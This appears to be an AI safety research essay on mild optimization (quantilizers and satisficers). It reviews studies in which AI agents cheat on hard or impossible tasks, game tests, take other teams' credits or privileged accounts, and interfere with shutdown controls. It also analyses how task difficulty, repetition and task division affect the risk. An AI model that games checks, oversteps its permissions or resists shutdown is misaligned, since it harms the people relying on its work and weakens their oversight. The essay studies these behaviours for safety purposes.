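| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models cheated more on the hard version. The increase for a single model such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 could be chance, but if each model's cheating were equally likely to rise or fall, the probability of all 13 rising would be 1 in 8,192.

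Training made a bigger difference than difficulty. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model, but V3 then learned mainly from examples, while R1-Zero learned by trying things and receiving rewards (reinforcement learning). R1-Zero cheated on 13.9% of the standard tasks, and V3 cheated on only 3.9% of the hard ones. Their training differed in other ways too, so Thaman doesn't attribute the whole gap to reinforcement learning. In the paperclip example, different training would change the agent's base distribution, while a harder goal would change which plans are good enough.

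Models also cheated when they probably didn't need to. When Thaman closed off most of the shortcuts, cheating fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, but the success rate only fell from 83.2% to 82.8%. Some of the cheating runs had counted as failures, so this doesn't show that the agent could have succeeded honestly in every run where it cheated. But one o3 agent that had copied leaked answers did the job properly once the leak was gone.

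Puzzles give a similar result. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested five models on the word game Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle, each at five levels of difficulty. A model could cheat by reading a hidden solution or by exploiting a bug. For most models and games, the rate of cheating rose steadily with difficulty. (Thaman mentions that Palisade Research, an AI safety group, had earlier reported similar behaviour in reasoning models playing chess.)

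The puzzle experiment has some weaknesses. Each model played each game only ten times at each level, so one run changes a rate by ten percentage points. The basic instructions didn't forbid looking at other files, and a model may have opened the solution while exploring them. Harder puzzles can also take longer, which gives a model more time to come across a shortcut, but that can't explain the result for Wordle, because Roth and colleagues made that game harder by allowing fewer guesses.

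### Tasks with no honest solution

If models cheat more on harder tasks, they might cheat most on impossible ones. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written specification. No program could both follow the specification and pass the tests, so any model that passed had cheated. The researchers told the models to follow the specification, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong.

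The experiment used 349 tasks based on repairs to real software and 103 based on programming-contest problems, each with two kinds of contradiction. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the repair tasks with one kind and 54% with the other, but on only 2.9% of the contest problems with the first kind. Passing without cheating was impossible in all three cases, so that impossibility can't explain the differences.

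Instructions strongly affected how often models cheated. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% of the time under the strictest one. In the loosest prompt, models were told to pass all the tests; in the strictest, they were told to stop if they found a flawed one. The prompts therefore differed in what counted as good enough as well as in how firmly they discouraged cheating. On the repair tasks, Zhong and colleagues also let models end a task by flagging it for a person. GPT-5's rate of cheating fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. The option to flag a task makes an impossible task easy to finish acceptably, because the agent only has to report the problem.

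Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more often on the impossible version of a repair task when the original task was easier, which seems to contradict the intuitive view. They suggest that a model may need to understand the software before it can cheat, and complicated software takes longer to understand.

If so, cheating depends on both how hard it is to do the job honestly and how hard it is to cheat. When Thaman made honest work harder without changing the shortcuts, cheating increased. In ImpossibleBench, honest success was always impossible, and cheating was presumably easier on the simpler tasks. Roth and colleagues found that models cheated less when the shortcut was harder to use. Similarly, if a harder order also made it harder for the paperclip agent to acquire anything, its acquiring share needn't rise.

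*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Judges classified the submitted solution as reward hacking in 57.1% of their judgements. The rate fell from 70.7% when agents had 100 rows of data to 47.9% when they had 100,000. More data usually makes a real pattern easier to find, so this fits the idea that agents cheat less on easier tasks. But the rate was only 16.3% on a task whose data contained no pattern, partly because of the scoring. Agents often looked at the answers, but the judges had instructions not to count this as hacking if the final solution didn't use the leaked answers and did about as well as chance.

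The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The test had over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR didn't report how the rate of cheating varied with task length, but its estimates of the model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, provide indirect evidence. The horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Such a large gap would be unlikely if the model had cheated only on short tasks. When METR discarded the cheating runs, it had no data left for several of the long tasks. But long tasks also contain more opportunities to cheat, and METR thinks that task and prompt wording affects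 the rate too.

### Blocked routes to money, accounts and machines

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, came closer to measuring resource acquisition. They gave ten models seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits, and the model can take another team's credits without the finance department's approval. In another, the model can submit a job under an account with more privileges than its own. Two others let it interfere with the controls that will shut down a machine or a training run. These four shortcuts provide money, access or protection from interference, so they count as resource acquisition. The remaining shortcuts, such as keeping hidden notes for later sessions, are less clear cases.

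The researchers ran every task three times per model in each of eight conditions, or 210 runs per condition. The table gives the number of runs with a shortcut for seven of the conditions, calculated from the reported rates.

| Condition | Runs with a shortcut | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, with a threat to existence added | 3 | 1.4% |
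| Rules about the shortcut vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

Blocking the official route led to about nine times as many shortcuts. The intuitive view predicts this, because blocking the route removes the good-enough plans that use only permitted means. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. Roth and colleagues also found that threats and pressure had little effect, and that two of their five models cheated less under pressure. A satisficer should behave this way, because making success more important doesn't change which plans achieve it.

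Whether a shortcut is useful also matters. In the two conditions where a shortcut was permitted, models almost never used it when it didn't help them, but they used it in 8.1% of runs when it did, even though the official route was open. So a model may take extra resources even when its task is easy, if nobody has told it not to.

When the official route was blocked, models still didn't take the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs. A satisficer with a fixed threshold would take it whenever it knew no other plan was good enough. Some of the models may not have realized the shortcut would work, but others plainly accepted failure. GPT-5.5 was still 500 credits short after using every permitted method, and it reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In the same situation, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team. The goal was equally hard for both, so the difference must come from the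 models. Across all conditions, two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 runs with shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues then retested the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts. With the official route blocked, the models took a shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Each of three changes reduced this to 4 of 18: reminding the models of the rules, stating the specific rule in the prompt, or giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. The samples are small, but as in ImpossibleBench, the models were less likely to overstep when they had an acceptable way to fail.

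Blocking a route is a crude way to vary difficulty because it makes honest success impossible, not just less likely. The experiment therefore compares only two extremes and can't show how difficult a task must be before shortcuts become common.

*SysAdmin* (2026) tested for power-seeking directly and found it in 1.82% of runs across all models and conditions. When the researchers explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to gain privileges and resist termination, an automated judge found power-seeking in all 40 runs, so the low overall rate probably isn't due to the judge missing cases. The judge may even be too strict, since human reviewers found 11 of the cases it flagged to be harmless. The overall rate suggests that models given an ordinary job seldom seek power without being told to, but it doesn't show how power-seeking depends on difficulty.

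### Failure before cheating

A task can be hard even if the model has no sign of it at the start. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had other AI models review the 86 runs with shortcuts, and in 83 of them the review confirmed a shortcut aimed at finishing the task. In 74 of those 83, the model had tried the official route first. This resembles the way Simon's searchers turn to new options when familiar ones fail.

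In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied three models and identified a pattern of internal activity that becomes stronger as a task goes badly. They extracted the pattern from everyday stories that contained no cheating. On difficult or impossible coding tasks, it grew stronger over the turns before a model cheated. Qwen3.6-27B cheated less when they weakened the pattern moderately, which suggests that the pattern helps to cause cheating, at least in this model. Weakening it further is not a safe way to prevent cheating, because it made the model misread failed tests as passes.

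In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern distinguished runs with cheating from honest successes but not from honest failures, so a model in the same internal state might either cheat or simply fail. If failure does lead to cheating, the relevant difficulty includes how often the agent has already failed, which can't be measured before it starts.

Models can also keep cheating after the difficulty that may have prompted it has passed. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games. The models often played several games before they first cheated, but after that they nearly always cheated again. An agent's base distribution can evidently change during a job, so an easy order may be less safe if it comes after a hard one.

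### Modest goals

Few experiments have given models a goal they could overshoot. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, told Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini to keep a quantity close to a target of 100. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to add, and then the quantity also rose or fell at random. Both models mostly managed this. When they had two independent quantities to control, they often did well for a while and then drove one far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini added more and more until the quantity was about 11,000 too high.

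The model was not pursuing its reward efficiently, even though this looks like the behaviour of a runaway maximizer. It earned one point for every unit it added, but once the quantity was more than 10 above the target, it lost ten points per step for every unit of deviation. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that the models began to copy their own recent actions. The experiment shows that an agent with a modest goal may still behave excessively if it loses track of the goal. It provides little evidence about power-seeking, since the models could only choose numbers. Both models were small and are now old, and the researchers did not report how often each kind of failure occurred.

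Studies from 2025 found that models often sabotaged shutdown while working on simple maths problems, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that later analysis traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions.

### An experiment that could decide between the views

None of these studies varied the size of the goal and the agent's permitted means independently while counting the resources it acquired without being asked. We can see why that would help if we give the paperclip agent an order for 9 or 18 boxes and enough wire to make at most 10 or 20. The last four columns of the table show how often it would acquire resources under four rules.

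| Order | Most it can make with its own wire | Picks among ordinary plans | Picks among outcomes | Always wants more certainty | Acquires only if it must |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 32% | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| 9 | 20 | 8% | 88% | 100% | 0% |
| 18 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 18 | 20 | 30% | 97% | 100% | 0% |

If acquisition depends on how close the order is to the agent's limit, an agent that picks among its ordinary plans should acquire resources about equally often for 9 boxes with wire for 10 and for 18 boxes with wire for 20. If large orders encourage acquisition for some other reason, such as the agent associating them with factories, the second rate should be clearly higher. An order for 18 boxes with wire for only 10 can't distinguish the four rules, because all four rules lead to the same behavior in that condition. Most experiments so far have concentrated on hard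 or impossible tasks, but easy orders would provide more evidence about which rule an agent follows.

The task's wording, apart from the numbers, should stay the same across runs, as should the time allowed and the opportunities to acquire resources. Otherwise a harder order might produce more acquisition because the agent spends longer looking around. Some runs should offer a resource that can't help with the order, to check that the agent acquires things because they are useful. Others should let the agent report that it can't fill the order, since the option to give up made a large difference in ImpossibleBench.

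To test the sceptics' view, the experimenters should record how much the agent acquires and whether it asks first, so that a request for one more roll of wire doesn't count the same as taking over the company's accounts.

The experiment would need many runs, because today's models rarely overstep on easy tasks. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 5% requires about 600 runs in each condition, or 2,400 for the four conditions in the table. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues estimate that repeating their 1,680 runs would cost around $300. At the same price per run, testing one model on the paperclip task would cost about $430. The researchers should then repeat the test on models with different training, because DeepSeek's two models gave very different results on identical tasks.

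## Which tasks can be given to a mildly optimizing agent

Until somebody runs an experiment like this, people have to judge from the description of a task whether a mildly optimizing agent can do it safely. Suppose they have a quantilizer that draws from its good-enough plans. That is already a generous assumption. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, a proponent of a related design called it an open problem how anyone would train one. Five questions about the task then matter most:

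- How often would ordinary conduct succeed? If a fraction q of ordinary plans is good enough, any harmful kind of plan becomes at most 1/q times as common as usual.
- How much certainty does the task demand? Asking for 99.99% instead of 95% can turn an easy task into a hard one.
- Does the agent already have what it needs?
- How many times will it do the task? A small risk adds up.
- May it build or alter other agents? The quantilizer's bound limits how often it starts another agent, but not what the new agent does afterwards.

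### Three tasks

The table answers these questions for three tasks of very different difficulty. The figures for the program are invented.

| | Filling a cauldron | Writing a program for $50 | Inventing whole-brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary success | Almost always | Half the time | Never so far |
| Certainty demanded | 95% | Passing a set of tests | Any real chance would do |
| Means | A bucket and a well | $50 of computing time | Nobody knows |
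| Repetition | Once | Perhaps thousands of times | Once |
| Other agents | Not needed | The program might start some | The result is a new kind of agent |

Filling the cauldron is a safe task only because of how we have set it up. If the cauldron leaks faster than one broomstick can refill it, every good-enough plan requires a second broomstick, and an agent that isn't allowed to build helpers can't do the job.

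The program has two features that *The advantage of not being open-ended* recommends for tasks in general. The first is a finite budget of some resource, such as time. An agent with $50, for example, can't keep checking its work forever, however much it doubts the result. The second is a test of whether the task is complete, which the computer can always run within that budget.

But a smaller budget also makes the task harder. Suppose half of all ordinary attempts succeed with $50 and one in a hundred succeeds with $5. Cutting the budget from $50 to $5 then raises the upper bound on the probability of any harmful kind of plan from 2 times its ordinary probability to 100 times. An office that cuts the budget to limit what its agent does may make the agent more likely to borrow another team's computers.

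The office can avoid this by accepting an honest report of failure once the money runs out. Nearly every ordinary attempt would then count as good enough. A quantilizer would still usually write the program, because programmers usually try before they give up. A satisficer that takes the quickest good-enough plan might report failure immediately, so the office should ask to see its attempts.

The question about other agents is difficult for this task because the agent produces software. Many programmers now hand parts of their work to AI agents, so a quantilizer that copies those programmers may often delegate work to other agents too. The office also needs a way to stop whatever the agent has started. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, likewise requires that if somebody presses an AI's abort button while it is building tiny machines, the machines switch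 off too.

Whole-brain emulation, Bensinger's example of a very hard task, does badly on every question except repetition and certainty. Yudkowsky suggests making an AI prefer plans that resemble ones people have already approved, so that it would cook a burrito rather than make one with nanotechnology, unless nanotechnology was necessary. Nobody has found a similarly familiar way to emulate a whole brain.

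### Supplying the means

People can make some tasks easier by providing what the agent lacks. Suppose the office orders 12 boxes from the paperclip agent, which has enough wire for 10. As before, 5% of its ordinary plans acquire resources. The table shows what happens if the office adds wire before the agent starts.

| Wire the agent has, in boxes | Difficulty in bits | Acquiring share |
|---|---|---|
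| 10 | 4.5 | 100% |
| 13 | 3.1 | 38% |
| 15 | 2.1 | 19% |
| 20 | 1.2 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 5% |

Wire for exactly 12 boxes would make no difference, because a plan that acquired no extra resources would have to waste nothing. A modest surplus provides most of the benefit. Wire for 15 boxes cuts the share of plans that acquire extra resources from 100% to 19%, and wire for 100 boxes cuts it to 5%.

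The office could instead let the agent find its own wire. This would save work, and the agent might get a better price, but the agent would then decide what to take and from whom, and people might find out only afterwards. Yudkowsky thinks an AI with a limited task should not want to control more resources than the task requires, and should ask its user before taking new ones or developing new technology.

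In a discussion of Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that an AI will soon be impractical if it has to ask a person to make every medium-term or long-term decision. To make those decisions well, people may need advice from other AI systems, which in turn need decisions from people. If every decision required advice from ten systems, and each system needed one decision from a person, there would be 1,000 decisions at the third level. Christiano proposed that the AI consult a person only occasionally and otherwise predict the answer. Yudkowsky replied that predicting people this well is probably much harder than getting a cautious AI to make a burrito without needless side effects.

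Supplying the wire in advance replaces many of these questions with one decision, but it doesn't make the agent less powerful. An agent with wire for 100 boxes can do the same things whether the office supplied the wire or the agent took it. The office is therefore better off providing wire than cash, and a temporary login than a permanent one.

An agent's skills are harder to limit than its materials. Yudkowsky argues in *Limited AGI* that an AI with limited tasks may need only limited material and cognitive powers, but that a general intelligence doesn't have one module for thinking about cars and another for thinking about planes. For the same reason, an office probably can't get an agent that programs well enough to write its software but not well enough to break into a neighbour's computer.

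### Repeating a task

Suppose one ordinary plan in a million is seriously harmful, and a quantilizer draws from the best hundredth of its plans. Then p = 0.000001 and q = 0.01, so the chance of a harmful plan is at most p/q, or 1 in 10,000. If the agent does N such tasks, we can add up the separate chances:

P(at least one harmful plan) ≤ N × p/q

For 1,000 tasks this comes to 10%. For 10,000 tasks it comes to 100%, so the bound no longer rules anything out.

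The next table shows how many tasks people can assign if they will accept a total risk of at most 10%.

| Chance q that an ordinary plan is good enough | Difficulty in bits | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100,000 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 50,000 |
| 1/10 | 3.3 | 10,000 |
| 1/100 | 6.6 | 1,000 |
| 1/10,000 | 13.3 | 10 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 19.9 | None |

Each extra bit of difficulty halves the number of tasks. Even an agent that imitates people perfectly reaches the limit after 100,000 tasks, as the people themselves would. A person doing one task a day would take more than 270 years to reach it, while an agent doing one a minute would take about ten weeks.

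The calculation assumes that p stays the same throughout. In the Wordle experiment, models that had cheated once nearly always cheated again, so a long series may be riskier than calculated.

It also covers only harm done by a single task. An agent might place 1,000 unremarkable orders for wire and end up with all the wire in the region. Carey points out that in a problem with many steps, the ranking should apply to the agent's whole policy. An office could therefore treat a year's 1,000 tasks as one plan and have the agent draw from the best 1% of ordinary year-long plans.

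Drawing once for the whole year gives the same 10% bound on harm done by single tasks. An ordinary year contains a harmful plan with a probability of at most 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001, and dividing by q = 0.01 makes that 0.1. The single draw also makes cornering the wire market at most 100 times as likely as in an ordinary year. If the agent instead draws separately for each task, a particular sequence of 1,000 choices can become up to 100<sup>1000</sup> times as likely, so the bound offers no protection. The disadvantage of the single draw is that the agent gets only a rather good year, one from the best hundredth of ordinary years, instead of the 1,000 excellent results it would get by drawing separately.

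Ranking every possible year would take far too long. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* avoids this for Markov decision processes by treating the hidden harm as an unknown penalty within the reward function, instead of an arbitrary penalty on the whole policy. It gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and concludes that quantilizing is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimization. This approach can handle a monopoly on wire if the penalty can be assigned to a state of the world, such as one where all the wire is in the agent's warehouse.

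### Dividing a hard task

Now suppose only one ordinary plan in a million achieves a goal. If p is also one in a million, p/q = 1 and the bound is useless. But suppose people can split the goal into three separate steps, and one ordinary plan in a hundred achieves each step. Together, the steps may be just as hard as the original goal, since 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001. However, the chance of a harmful plan is at most 1 in 10,000 for each step, so it is at most 3 in 10,000 overall.

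Dividing a goal into steps helps because the agent selects less severely each time. To achieve the whole goal with one plan, it has to keep only a millionth of its ordinary plans, and the harmful ones may be among those it keeps. With three steps, it keeps a hundredth of its plans each time, so harm that belongs to one step becomes at most 100 times as common. By the same calculation, 20 steps of 10 bits each would achieve a 200-bit goal with a total risk of at most about 2%.

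These figures apply only to harm contained in one step. For example, an office might divide the writing of a payroll program into three jobs. In the first, the agent decides which files the program can read, and one ordinary plan in a hundred gives it access to everyone's salary. In the second, the agent decides whether the program can use the internet, and one plan in a hundred lets it publish files online. In the third, the agent decides whether the program runs automatically, and one plan in a hundred has it run every night. Each of these choices is harmless without the other two, but together they publish the whole company's salaries online overnight.

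If people make these choices independently, all three occur together once in a million times. But the quantilizer can make each choice up to 100 times as common, and the factors multiply:

0.000001 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 1

So the agent could publish the salaries every time. This is the worst case, in which each choice helps its own step succeed. If none of them helps, the risk stays at one in a million. For a harm that needs only two particular steps and has the same ordinary probability, the risk is at most 1%. A person who reviews all three choices together before the program runs may well catch the problem, which is a good reason to focus people's limited attention on how the steps fit together.

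Gradual improvement can have the same weakness, though it seems gentler than asking for the best work at once. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggested asking a model for the work of a fairly good biologist, then feeding its output back into it so that its standard for fairly good work slowly rises. If each round keeps the best tenth of the previous round's work, a kind of plan can become ten times as common each time, so six rounds are enough to remove any protection against a one-in-a-million plan. The post's author found it quite plausible that a continuous path could lead from an average human to a very dangerous AI.

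Dividing a task also requires someone to know the steps. The office can list the parts of a payroll program, but no one can yet list all the steps for whole-brain emulation, and finding them is probably much of the difficulty.

### Whether the most useful tasks are too hard

Some researchers mainly want AI to perform a pivotal act, which is an action that decisively improves humanity's long-term prospects, for example by ending the period in which somebody might build a catastrophic AI. Pivotal acts are hard almost by definition, because if ordinary actions had a good chance of achieving one, somebody would probably have done it already.

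Arbital presents a task-directed AI as a compromise. It follows a series of limited orders from people instead of pursuing long-term aims of its own. It doesn't have to be as powerful as possible, and people only need to explain what counts as, say, a safe cure for cancer, rather than everything they value. Arbital suggests that this might make the problem "insanely difficult" instead of "impossibly difficult", while leaving the AI powerful enough for pivotal acts. It also warns that such an AI will remain a temptation to its users for as long as they have it.

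So a limited task can still be hard. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* describes the goal as getting an AI to carry out a "pivotal superhuman engineering task". If the task is superhuman, copying human habits gives almost no protection.

Turner noticed this tension when he extended his theorems to satisficers. He wanted a decision procedure that would find plans for a pivotal act but also fail gracefully if someone set it up slightly wrong. Imitating people helps with the second aim at the expense of the first. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* similarly argues that a model that produces one sample of what a good person would do is very unlikely to take over the world, but just as unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry.

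Taking the best of more samples improves results only slowly. A thousand samples provide about 10 bits of selection, and a million provide about 20. More samples also make strange results more likely, such as a model imitating a deceptive AI that is posing as a brilliant biologist. MIRI mentions a refinement called targeted-impact quantilization, which requires low impact only in a restricted domain and might bring more of the benefits of maximizing without a proportional increase in risk. The post on generative models says it is unclear how this improves the tradeoff.

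A commenter there replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't imitate people, if the examples they learn from are safe and the task needs little filtering. Tasks that need little filtering are easy ones, so the reply helps only if easy tasks are worth doing.

### Ordinary work in large amounts

*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues that the world could become safe through the work of many institutions, without a single pivotal act by any of them. It argues that this would be safer than one laboratory planning to do it all alone, because of how other laboratories and militaries would react, but acknowledges that the coordination would be very difficult. A commenter on *Pivotal acts means something specific* similarly complains that the term "pivotal act" encourages people to look for heroic actions, which are mostly not how complex systems become safer.

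Neither argument shows that the necessary work is easy. But a process with many contributors has room for jobs that people already know how to do but don't have time for, such as checking software for security holes or testing other AI systems. An agent that did these jobs to an ordinary standard could be very valuable if it did many of them quickly.

A task that must be done quickly isn't necessarily difficult in the sense that matters here. Hardly any programmer can write a week's worth of code in an hour, but an agent that writes the same code in the same way is carrying out an ordinary plan unusually fast. For such tasks, the base distribution should describe what people do rather than how long they take.

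One pivotal act that researchers have discussed is for an AI to emulate the brains of fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that they do 500,000 years of research in one year. The value would come from a huge amount of fairly ordinary research. If AI systems could do that research directly, nobody would have to invent whole-brain emulation first. But so much research could together produce extraordinary results, including dangerous ones that no single project would have produced, and bounding each project separately would not guard against them.

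Rare accidents also add up when a task is repeated many times. Yudkowsky's standard example of a task is painting every car on Earth pink. Painting one car is easy, and the agent could copy an ordinary painter exactly. But if there are a billion cars and one ordinary paint job in a million uses poisonous paint, the agent will still use poisonous paint on about a thousand cars. A human workforce would too, but it would work more slowly, and somebody might notice the first few cases and change the paint.
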